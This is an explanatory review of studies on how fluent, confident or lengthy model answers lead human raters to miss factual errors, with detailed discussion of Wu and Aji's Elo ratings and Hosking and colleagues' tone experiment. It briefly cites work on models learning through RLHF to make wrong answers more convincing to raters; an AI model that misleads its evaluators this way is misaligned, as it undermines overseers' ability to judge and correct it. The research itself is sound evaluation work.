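# How fluent, polished text hides errors from human raters of language models

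## Rating tasks and planted errors: how the studies work

A language model is a program that writes text on request, such as answers to questions, summaries, translations and computer code. Companies and researchers ask people to rate that text. The ratings help decide which of two models looks better, and developers use them to train new models. Both uses depend on raters noticing when the text is wrong. Researchers have tested whether they do, paying particular attention to text that is wrong but well written.

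Suppose a user asks when doctors first treated a diabetic patient with insulin. One model answers, "Doctors in Toronto first gave insulin to a patient in 1931, when they injected a fourteen-year-old boy." Another answers, "Doctors in Toronto first gave insulin to a pateint in 1922, when they injected a fourteen-year-old boy." The second answer has a misspelled word but the right date, while the first gives a date nine years too late. Anyone who reads English can see the misspelling, but to catch the wrong date a reader has to know the right one already or look it up.

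Fluency is how grammatical, natural and easy to read a text is, regardless of whether it is true. Polish is fluency plus good organisation, a professional tone and tidy presentation. Assertiveness is how confidently a text states its claims. It can vary independently of fluency, since "it may have been around 1931" reads as smoothly as "it was 1931". A reader who accepts a wrong date may have trusted it because the prose was easy to read, or may simply not know the right one. Researchers can tell which only by running an experiment that varies fluency and errors separately.

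### Ways of rating an answer

The most common task is the overall rating, a single judgement that covers every quality at once. It can be a score or a choice between answers. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers (people hired online for short tasks) score outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria the workers thought important. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) showed crowd workers a question with two answers and asked which was better, allowing ties. With an overall rating, raters decide for themselves how to weigh truth against everything else. If somebody prefers the 1931 answer, we can't tell whether they missed the wrong date or saw it and minded the spelling more.

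Hosking and colleagues used a checklist to ask about errors directly. They gave a separate group of crowd workers ten yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it was factually incorrect, contradicted itself or contained spelling or grammar mistakes.

In span annotation, the rater marks the exact words where an error lies. Translation researchers use a version called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The rater gives each marked error a category, such as grammar or mistranslation, and a severity, major or minor (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025, *MQM Re-Annotation*). A formula, not the rater, then produces the overall score by weighting the errors, mainly by severity, and adding them up.

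In some studies, raters instead give a verdict or write a review. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people how confident they were that an output was correct, in five steps from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to review code written by ChatGPT and point out its faults. The median review took around fifty minutes, far longer than most ratings take.

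"Expert" means something different in each of these studies. Wu and Aji's expert annotators held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Riley and colleagues used professional translators who regularly do MQM work. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the three authors supplied the "expert" labels themselves.

### What happens to the ratings

The Elo system, which comes from chess, can rank models using raters' choices between pairs of answers. Each model gets a rating, and the difference between two models' ratings is used to predict how often one will beat the other. Models with equal ratings have even odds, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time.

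Developers can use the same choices to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly on the reward model. They use the reward model in place of raters because having a person judge every trial output would cost too much.

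An early and influential version came from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers to the same request, to be put in order of preference. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. For each pair, training makes this quantity smaller:

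−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the request, y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other answer, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the predicted probability that a person would prefer y_w. The loss shrinks as the score for y_w rises above the score for y_l.

This formula accounts for truth only through the rater's judgment. If contractors prefer the 1931 answer, training raises its score relative to the correct one. When evaluating outputs, contractors also marked whether they contained made-up information, but the reward model learned from the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, but two people who don't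 know when insulin came into use can agree on the wrong answer.

Lambert also points out that the "chosen" answer in a preference dataset is often just the better of the options shown, and every option may be wrong. Any errors the raters overlook carry over into the reward model. Wen and colleagues tested whether training then makes wrong answers more convincing.

The September 2026 version of Lambert's book treats RLHF as one of several stages in this kind of training. Developers can reward correctness directly when a computer can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming. AI models now supply some of the preferences, though leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

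### Three ways to study missed errors

To find out whether raters miss errors, a researcher must know independently where the errors are. The most direct way is to plant them. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write both correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions. GPT-4 sometimes left out the flaw it was supposed to include, so they checked all the answers by hand and edited them where necessary. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and explain each one as if they had caught it in a review.

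Planting errors lets researchers compare ratings of a sound version and a flawed version of the same text, so any difference is hard to attribute to the topic. For this reason, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to AI answers and refusals, used true and false answers created for each question instead of collecting naturally occurring false answers.

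Studies that plant errors can't establish a general catch rate for the errors models make by themselves. McAleese and colleagues thought their inserted bugs were more severe on average than their natural ones and harder for people to spot. One reason for the difference in difficulty is that a rater had already caught every natural bug once. Another is that the contractors were told to check that an AI reviewer missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, which pushed them towards subtle bugs.

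In other settings, planted errors could well be easier to catch than natural ones. Venkat and Anjali (2026) study models that answer questions by querying databases. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, they give an illustration based on real cases. A model is asked how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. It counts the rows whose location column names that state and reports 2, but the true figure is 213 because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The query runs and the arithmetic is right. Someone asked to plant an error in a correct answer would more likely change a digit, which a reviewer would see by comparing the answer with the query result.

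Work on automatic error detectors gives some evidence that the difference between planted and natural errors matters. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), detectors trained on artificial errors did very well on new artificial errors, but further training did not reliably improve their performance on errors that summarising programs had made. Human raters are a different case, but the rate at which they catch one set of planted errors may also not hold for other errors. A comparison between two conditions that use the same planted errors is more reliable.

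Studies also need to limit the number of planted errors in each text, because a text with many mistakes puts the reader on guard. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, spread twelve planted errors over three copies of each paper to keep the number per copy small.

A different design keeps the task the same and changes the style. Hosking and colleagues put an instruction in front of each request, telling the model, for instance, to respond cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. The raters saw only the output. If raters mark fewer factual errors in the authoritative answers, the style may be responsible. But the model writes a new text each time, and an instruction about tone can also change the content, so the authoritative answers might actually contain fewer errors. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 examples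 for each error type themselves and used the results to estimate the true error rates. The design isolates a feature of style well, provided their check is sound.

The remaining design uses the natural errors in model output, with none planted, and compares ordinary ratings with a more careful check. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and compared their verdicts with those of three to five people who had no time limit. For computer programs, they gave raters ten minutes and compared their verdicts with the results of a set of tests, 34 per problem on average. A verdict that a study treats as true is called a gold label. Because the errors are the model's own, the results are better evidence about real rating work than those of a planted-error study, but they are weaker evidence about causes. A rater who misses a natural error in a fluent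 answer was also short of time, perhaps lacked the expertise to judge it, and may have been reading an answer that was long and confident as well.

Gold labels also contain errors. Riley and colleagues had professional translators review their own earlier error annotations. The translators left more than 80% of their old marks unchanged, but they also marked errors they had missed the first time. These new marks equaled 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German.

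A closer check can also accept errors that aren't there. The same researchers added false error marks to randomly chosen words that no annotator had marked, and the translators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. When a gold label misses errors, it probably makes the ordinary raters look more accurate than they are, because they most likely missed the same errors and those misses aren't counted.

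### Counting catches and misses

Four imaginary raters each judge the same 100 answers, 40 wrong and 60 right, and flag or approve each one. A rater's catch rate is the share of the 40 wrong answers that the rater flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of those 40 that the rater approves. The false alarm rate is the share of the 60 right answers that the rater flags.

| Rater | Wrong answers caught (of 40) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | False alarms (of 60 right answers) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
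|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28 (70%) | 12 (30%) | 6 (10%) | 82 |
| Ben | 15 (37.5%) | 25 (62.5%) | 1 (1.7%) | 74 |
| Chloe | 15 (37.5%) | 25 (62.5%) | 18 (30%) | 57 |
| Dan | 2 (5%) | 38 (95%) | 3 (5%) | 59 |

The names of these measures vary. Wen and colleagues call false acceptance the "false positive rate" because a positive verdict in their study means the rater thinks the output is correct. Where "positive" means the rater has detected an error, a false positive is a false alarm, which is roughly the opposite mistake.

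Dan approves 95 of the 100 answers and flags right and wrong ones at the same rate, so his flags don't help identify the wrong ones. Since 40 of the answers are wrong, he gets 59 verdicts right, one fewer than if he had approved everything. Suppose he and Ana then rate 1,000 answers, of which only 40 are wrong, and each flags right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Ana catches 28 errors but raises false alarms on 96 of the 960 right answers, so 892 of her verdicts (89.2%) are correct. Dan catches 2 errors and raises 48 false alarms, so 914 of his (91.4%) are correct. Dan has the higher overall accuracy even though he missed 38 of the 40 errors. As models improve and errors become rarer, overall accuracy becomes a worse measure of whether raters can find them.

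### Poor discrimination and a lenient threshold

Ben and Chloe both catch 15 of the 40 wrong answers, so they would look equally good in a study that contained only wrong answers. Including right answers shows the difference between them, because Ben flags one of those and Chloe flags 18.

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains the difference. Each answer leaves the rater with some degree of suspicion, and the rater flags it if that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but some of them look fine, and some right answers look odd. Discrimination is how well the rater's suspicion separates wrong answers from right ones. Chloe has poor discrimination, since right and wrong answers look much alike to her. Ben can tell them apart fairly well but has a high threshold, so he flags an answer only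 when he is nearly sure it is wrong.

The standard measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"). To compute it, researchers convert the catch rate and the false alarm rate to positions on a bell curve, in standard deviations, and subtract the second from the first. Ana and Ben both score about 1.8, Chloe 0.2 and Dan zero. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, as is usually assumed, Ana and Ben are equally good at telling right from wrong, and Ana is just readier to object. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a similar example from memory research, in which one person gets 84% of the items right and another 74%, but both have a d′ of 2.0 and differ only in where they set the threshold. Wixted adds that testing people on only one kind of item, which makes it impossible to separate discrimination from threshold, is still a surprisingly common mistake.

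Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the same framework for people who check the output of AI systems. Applied to fluency, it separates two ways good prose could lower the catch rate. Good prose might make wrong answers look more like right ones, which is a loss of discrimination, or it might make a rater more willing to approve any answer, right or wrong, which is a shift in the threshold. Instructions and incentives can move a threshold, so a developer could tell raters to be stricter and accept more false alarms. But a rater who can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs more time or something to check them against, such as a source or a test to run.

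This is why a study needs correct items alongside the wrong ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* included a clean copy of every paper for this purpose. Wixted notes that asking raters to choose between a right and a wrong answer avoids the threshold, because they only have to pick whichever looks more suspect. That works when researchers ask which answer is correct, but most rating tasks have raters choose the better answer instead.

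## False facts against bad grammar: Wu and Aji's flawed answers

Wu and Aji asked their raters which of two answers was better, not which was correct. Their study, posted in 2023 and published in January 2025, compared answers containing false statements with answers that were ungrammatical or just short. The abstract reports that raters judged factual errors less harshly than bad grammar or brevity. That is true of some of their raters, but not of their experts, who judged answers with several factual errors harshly.

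### Twelve versions of each answer

Wu and Aji took their questions from a public set of 80 for testing chatbots. They dropped the ones on coding, mathematics and numerical estimation because judging the answers can take special knowledge, and the creative ones because judging those is partly a matter of taste. The 40 they kept cover general topics, knowledge, common sense and counterfactuals, such as alternative histories.

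GPT-4 answered each question in six ways and wrote each version at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. One version was correct. Three had factual errors, with one minor error in the first, about three minor errors in the second, and about three major errors in the third. For the other two, GPT-4 posed as an English learner who got the facts right. The "advanced" learner made two or three small mistakes, mostly in spelling, and the "intermediate" learner made at least five serious grammar mistakes.

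One question asked for the best ways to deal with stress. The answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "practicing the art of Floga, a combination of Flute-playing and Yoga", which readers can recognize as wrong without looking anything up. The answer with minor errors is harder to judge. It suggested sleeping ten hours and meditating with an invented professional called John Zen, and a reader could reasonably let both pass. The intermediate learner's answer began, "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

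Wu and Aji told GPT-4 to put five or more major language errors into the intermediate learner's answers, compared with about three factual errors in the worst of the false answers. No common scale measures both kinds of mistake, so a result such as "bad grammar lowers ratings more than false facts" holds only for these amounts. The ranking might well have been different with one grammatical error and five false statements.

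### The raters

Twelve versions make 66 pairs. Wu and Aji used every pair, in both orders, for all 40 questions, which comes to 5,280 comparisons. They hired 377 crowd workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Each comparison got a single verdict, and each worker gave about 14.

Wu and Aji chose the 20 experts for their degrees, not for knowledge of the subjects in the questions. Each expert judged ten comparisons from a sample of 200, after attending two tutorials on the rating criteria, and took about two minutes per comparison. If the experts did better than the crowd, the reason could be education, training, time or motivation. Two language models, GPT-4 itself and Anthropic's Claude-1, also judged the answers for comparison.

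### From verdicts to Elo ratings

Wu and Aji treated each version as a player and each comparison as a game. Before a game between versions A and B, the Elo system calculates an expected score for A from the current ratings, R_A and R_B:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, A's new rating is

R_A + 32 × (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is the score A actually got. All versions start at 1000. When two versions with that rating meet, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. Beating a weak opponent earns less. A version rated 1200 has an expected score of 0.849 against one rated 900, and it gains only about five points by winning.

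The final ratings depend partly on the order of the games, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times with the games shuffled. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) found in simulations that rankings based on a single order were unstable when two models were closely matched, and that they became steadier with at least 100 orders. But different raters or questions would also have produced different verdicts, and shuffling does nothing to reduce that source of noise.

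The same formula converts a gap between two final ratings into an expected score. In the crowd's ratings, the correct long answers were at 1091 and the long answers with several major errors were at 1025. That 66-point gap gives the correct answer an expected score of 59%. Because ties count as half a win, this corresponds to about 55 wins, 9 ties and 36 losses in 100 comparisons at the crowd's average rate of ties.

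### What the crowd and the experts preferred

| Version | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

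Length mattered most to the crowd raters. They ranked all six long versions above all six short ones, regardless of errors. A long answer with several major factual errors had an expected score of 58% against an error-free short answer.

Crowd raters showed almost no preference between long answers with major factual errors and long answers with grammatical errors. Those with major factual errors rated ten Elo points higher, which gives an expected score of 51%. Answers with only one minor factual error led the ungrammatical ones by 59 points, an expected score of 58%.

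The experts' preferences were quite different. Against a long answer with major factual errors, a correct long answer had an expected score of 83%, and one with true facts but bad grammar had 78%. The experts were fairly forgiving about language, rating the correct answer only 54 Elo points above the ungrammatical one, which gives it an expected score of 58% against that answer. Among full-length answers, the only false ones they rated above the ungrammatical ones were those with a single minor error.

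So the abstract's claim matches the crowd's ratings loosely and the experts' ratings badly, but it matches the two language models' ratings better. GPT-4 rated the long answers with major factual errors at 861 and the ungrammatical ones at 771, and Claude-1 rated the false answers 75 points above the ungrammatical ones.

The crowd's ten-point preference for false facts over bad grammar could easily be chance, and so could the experts' 54-point penalty for bad grammar. The crowd's 66-point penalty for major factual errors is probably real, as is the experts' 270-point one. Each version appeared in 880 of the crowd's comparisons but only about 33 of the experts'. A rough calculation that treats the comparisons as independent gives a standard error of about 15 points for the difference between two crowd ratings and about 75 for the difference between two expert ratings. The true standard errors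 are probably larger, because the same 40 questions and the same raters recur.

Wu and Aji defend the size of the expert sample by noting that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player, and each version was compared at least 28 times. That may be enough for a rough ranking, but 200 comparisons spread over 66 pairs leave about three per pair, so the 83% is mostly inferred from how each version did against other versions. Thirty-odd comparisons may also be too few for a version that starts at 1000 to reach its proper rating, in which case the experts' preferences were stronger than the ratings suggest.

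### Indecisive or inconsistent?

Human ratings stayed close to 1000, and Wu and Aji conclude that people were indecisive, noting that they declared more ties than the language models did. "Indecisive" seems reasonable for the experts, who called 20% of their comparisons a tie. But the crowd workers declared a tie only 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-4. The crowd workers' ratings bunched together because so many of their picks cancelled each other out.

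Agreement between the crowd and the experts looks just as bad. Wu and Aji measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The kappa was 0.08. Given how often each group chose each verdict, this implies that they gave the same verdict about 43% of the time, compared with about 38% by chance. The experts agreed only slightly more with the language models (0.09 with GPT-4 and 0.14 with Claude-1), while the two models reached 0.51 with each other.

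Attentive raters can disagree about whether a clumsy but true answer is better than a smooth but false one, so low agreement doesn't prove that the raters were careless. But many of the pairs didn't involve that trade-off. When a correct long answer was paired with a long answer containing major errors, the two differed by design mainly in their facts, and the crowd's expected score for the correct answer was still only 59%.

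### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji blamed part of the problem on the single overall rating, so they asked judges for three verdicts instead. For each pair of answers, judges said which was more accurate (factually correct and logically consistent), which was more helpful, and which had the better language. Wu and Aji then calculated a separate set of Elo ratings for each criterion.

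This table compares the original overall ratings with the new accuracy ratings.

| Version | Crowd, overall | Crowd, accuracy | Experts, overall | Experts, accuracy | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1056 | 1162 | 1180 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 963 | 1029 | 1040 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Major factual errors, long | 1025 | 1030 | 892 | 963 | 861 | 794 |
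| Grammatical errors, long | 1015 | 1015 | 1108 | 1076 | 771 | 1018 |

GPT-4's ranking changed completely when Wu and Aji asked only about accuracy instead of asking for an overall verdict. The expected score of an ungrammatical answer against one with major factual errors rose from 37% to 78%, and the short correct answer went from well below the long answers with minor errors to above them. GPT-4 had evidently been able to spot many of the errors when giving overall verdicts. In some of its written explanations for those verdicts, it pointed out the false statements but still preferred the false answer to a short correct one. The problem was how it weighed the errors, and a separate question about accuracy helps with that.

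The crowd workers did no better when judging accuracy alone. A correct long answer had an expected score of 54% against one with major factual errors, compared with 59% in the overall ratings. The workers again placed all six long versions above all six short ones, though brevity doesn't make an answer less accurate. The short correct answers were rated 963, and the short answers with several major errors were rated 955.

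The experts already gave facts a lot of weight, so they had less to gain from rating accuracy separately. Correct long answers scored 217 points higher than those with major errors in the experts' accuracy ratings and 270 points higher in their overall ratings. The samples are so small that the difference between these two gaps means little.

The comparison is unfair in one way, because GPT-4 answered a separate query for each criterion. People answered all three questions on one screen, where an impression of one quality can affect the rating of another. Wu and Aji saw a little of this effect when they gave GPT-4 all three questions in one prompt. It then rated the long answers with one minor factual error as more accurate than the short correct ones. It still rated the ungrammatical answers as more accurate than those with major factual errors, so the shared prompt undid only part of the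 improvement. The study did not test whether crowd workers would do better with the accuracy question on its own screen.

### Did fluent prose hide the errors?

If fluency hides errors, a false statement should lower an answer's rating less in fluent prose than in clumsy prose. Testing this requires four kinds of answer: true and fluent, true and ungrammatical, false and fluent, and false and ungrammatical. Wu and Aji included all but the last. In the crowd's ratings, major factual errors lowered a fluent answer's score by 66 points, but we don't know whether the same errors would have lowered an ungrammatical answer's score by more, less or the same amount. Later experiments have varied fluency and errors separately.

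The study measures how heavily raters penalise one flaw compared with another. A light penalty for Floga could mean either that raters missed the nonsense or that they didn't much mind it.

The language ratings, meant to show whether people can recognise good English, make the fluency explanation less likely for the crowd workers. In their ratings, a correct long answer had an expected score of only 56% against a long answer by the intermediate learner, which had at least five serious mistakes in about 100 words. The figure was 66% for the experts and 99% for GPT-4. If the workers barely notice the difference between fluent and broken English when asked about it directly, it is hard to see how fluency could stop them noticing the false facts. Hurried reading would explain why they missed both the language mistakes and the false facts.

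Factual errors may also have lowered the experts' language ratings. The experts rated the long answers with major factual errors at 1010 for language, close to the ungrammatical ones at 992 and well below the correct ones at 1109, although the false answers were supposed to be well written. The experts may have noticed the errors and marked the whole answer down, but the low rating could also be due to chance or to tone, which Wu and Aji counted as part of language.

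Wu and Aji did combine length with factual errors, so their figures allow a small test of whether longer text hides mistakes. Major errors lowered the crowd's scores by 66 points for long answers and 33 for short ones. The experts' scores fell by 270 and 197. If extra length hid errors, the drop should be smaller for long answers, especially since the same number of errors is spread over twice as many words. It was larger in both groups, though the differences could be due to chance. The crowd seems simply to have preferred more text, strongly enough to outweigh the errors.

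### How closely did the crowd read?

Wu and Aji made workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict, to encourage them to read both answers properly. That isn't long enough to read two long answers. Brysbaert's review of 190 studies, *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most people between 175 and 300. Two long answers total about 200 words and would take an average reader about 50 seconds to read, before any time for thinking or checking. In 20 seconds, that reader gets through about 80 words, less than one long answer.

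Some workers surely took longer than the minimum, but evidence from the same marketplace suggests that many may not have. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, paid workers to rate stories of up to 150 words on four qualities. When they discarded the ratings of everyone whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, they lost about 42% of the data. The marketplace recorded a mean of 360 seconds per task for one worker, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds.

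Wu and Aji also accepted only workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%. Such filters probably screen out fewer careless workers than they seem to. Karpinska and colleagues required the same success rate and 10,000 completed tasks, and hurried workers still supplied 35% of the ratings. They suspect this is because people who post tasks rarely reject any work, so nearly every worker has an excellent record. But they also found that workers judged better when they saw a machine's story next to a human one, and Wu and Aji's workers did see their answers side by side.

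The problem has persisted. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowd workers passed an attention check meant to be simple and easy to see, even though the researchers had screened them, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing.

For these reasons, the crowd's figures are good evidence that one verdict from a hurried, anonymous worker is a poor guide to whether an answer is true, but much weaker evidence about other raters, such as trained contractors who have several minutes for each answer and a reason to care.

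### A later study with planted errors

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest later work is *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* by Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), who mainly tested automated judges but also collected human verdicts. They had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 prompts that call for several sentences of factual detail. They then planted one to three errors by hand in one of the two answers, such as wrong names, numbers or dates, and tried to leave the style alone. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer.

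Three annotators without special expertise judged every pair. They called 18% of the pairs a tie on average and chose the answer without planted errors in 77% of the rest. Counting each tie as half a win, as the Elo system does, gives that answer a score of about 72%. In Wu and Aji's study, the crowd's ratings gave a correct long answer an expected score of 52% against one with a single minor error and 58% against one with several.

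The comparison is loose, because the questions, the errors and the raters all differ. Still, the newer result counts against the idea that ordinary people can't find factual errors in well-written text, because these annotators did much better than chance when both answers were fluent. The answers in each pair were alike in style and quality, which may have helped by leaving little except the facts to choose between. The annotators may also have read more carefully.

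They still preferred the answer with the planted errors in nearly a quarter of the pairs where they made a choice. Findeis and colleagues suggest that an annotator faced with many factual statements can easily miss a false one and fall back on writing style. That is plausible, but both answers in their pairs were well written, so we can't tell from the human verdicts whether worse prose would have made the errors easier to catch.

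## The same requests answered in a confident or a hesitant tone: Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo

Findeis and colleagues planted errors in answers and tried to keep the style unchanged. In a paper posted in 2023 and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, Hosking and colleagues instead had models answer the same requests in different tones, without planting errors. In confident answers, crowd workers reported about a tenth as many factual errors as the researchers found in their own check, compared with more than half as many in hesitant answers. The paper begins with a separate study of how much errors affect an answer's overall score and whether a bad impression of an answer makes people doubt its facts.

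### What lowers an overall score

Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts, four fifths written by language models and the rest by people. The requests were to summarise a news article, write a product description or explain how to do something. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score, and another checked it against the ten-question checklist. The checklist covered factual errors, self-contradiction, poor English, harmful content, acting like a person, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong format, irrelevance and misrepresenting the request.

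The researchers then used Lasso regression to predict the overall scores from the errors. This method gives each type of error a weight, the number of points it takes off the score, and sets the weight to zero if the error adds little to the prediction. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered scores, but by much less. The four rarest errors got a weight of zero, but they were too rare for this to show much about whether people mind them.

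Rarity doesn't explain the small weight for factual errors. Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors most, but crowdworkers marked factual errors in 6% of the texts and refusals in only 2%.

A better explanation may be that the factual marks were unreliable, since random noise in a predictor also shrinks its weight towards zero. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 (maximum 1) and got 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of all. They call this good agreement, but AC1 tends to be high when most answers are "no". Raters who each marked 16% of the texts at random would also score about 0.64. A majority vote among four such raters would mark about 7% of the texts, close to the 6% the crowd marked. The marks weren't necessarily random, but the agreement score doesn't rule out that they were, and the researchers didn't check this study's marks against their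 own.

So the small weight could mean that the scoring group missed factual errors or didn't mind them, but it could also mean that the checklist group marked the wrong texts.

### Right facts under the wrong request

To test whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a text that the same model had written for a different request. For example, a correct guide to changing a bicycle tyre might appear under a request to summarise an article about an election. Raters scored the mismatched text lower than the matching one more than 97% of the time.

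The guide is irrelevant to the election, but its claims about tyres are still true. Raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request, but they marked the mismatched texts as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the matched ones. They didn't mark them as repetitive or badly formatted more often.

Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of a text and let it influence how they judge the details, which psychologists call a halo effect. Some raters may instead have ignored the instructions and taken "factually incorrect" to mean "not a correct answer to this request". That would explain the marks for factual errors but not the extra marks for self-contradiction, which does not depend on the request.

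In this test, a bad impression led raters to report errors that weren't there. This doesn't show that a good impression makes people overlook real errors, though the same habit of judgement could cause both.

The people with the checklist also gave an overall score, and their scores followed almost every type of error more closely than those of the separate scoring group. The researchers conclude that the checklist primed the people using it to care about errors. The halo effect could produce the same result without priming, because someone who dislikes a text may both mark it as wrong and score it low.

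### Making a model sound sure or unsure

For the tone study, Hosking and colleagues collected 1,500 new outputs from five models. They replaced the human texts with output from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. To get assertive answers, they gave the model a hidden instruction to write as if it knew the topic well, and to get cautious answers, they told it to write as if it didn't. With two other instructions, they asked for either simple language suited to a child or an expert's long words and technical terms. The remaining outputs had no extra instruction.

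A separate group of crowd workers rated how assertive and complex each output was, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions worked. Answers in simple language also tended to seem less assertive, so the two qualities weren't fully independent.

The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B gave a recipe with quantities if instructed to be assertive. If instructed to be cautious, it gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead, with the false claim that distillation removes the alcohol. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their main comparison, but including them did not change the conclusions much.

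### Errors reported and errors found

This table compares the crowd's error rates with those from the researchers' own check of 300 outputs, again without refusals.

| Instruction | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Ratio | Misrepresents request, crowd | Misrepresents request, researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
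| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% | 4.1% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% | 2.4% | 10.2% | 24% |

The crowd reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in assertive ones, but the researchers found more in the assertive ones. Dividing the crowd's rate by the researchers' gives a rough estimate of the share of errors the crowd caught. For ordinary answers, this is 4.3 divided by 20.3, or about 21%.

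If the researchers' error rates are accurate, these ratios are upper limits on the share of errors the crowd caught, because some of the answers it marked may have been correct. In 1,000 cautious answers, the researchers' rate implies 125 with factual errors, and the crowd would mark 71. If all 71 had errors, the crowd caught 57% of the 125. If 35 of the 71 were correct, it caught 36, or 29%. In 1,000 assertive answers, the rates imply 246 with errors and 22 marked, so the crowd caught at most 9%.

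That rate comes from a small sample. The researchers' percentages correspond to factual errors in 12 of 59 ordinary answers, 6 of 48 cautious ones and 14 of 57 assertive ones. If the true rate for assertive answers were 15%, near the bottom of the plausible range, the ceiling would rise from 9% to about 15%.

The crowd's figures are also majority verdicts from several raters, so an error that only one of them noticed is usually not counted. If four raters each independently had a 20% chance of catching an error, their combined verdict would catch it about 10% of the time. Individual raters may have noticed around twice as many errors in assertive answers as the ratio suggests.

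### Was it the tone?

The crowd marked factual errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in assertive ones. With more than 200 answers in each group, that difference is unlikely to be chance. If tone had no effect on raters, cautious answers should have contained about three times as many errors as assertive ones, but the researchers found about half as many. Their sample was small, but the upper end of a rough 95% interval for the true ratio is still only about 1.2.

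Length is a more serious problem. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. This probably explains why they found fewer errors in those answers, and it may also have made the remaining errors easier to catch, since raters had less to check.

The instructions told raters to use Wikipedia or Google to look for inaccurate facts, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain the errors they missed. But raters earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read the request, which sometimes included a whole news article, read both answers and go through the checklist for each, so they can't have looked up many claims. A confident tone may have persuaded them that they didn't need to, though the paper doesn't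 report how often anyone searched.

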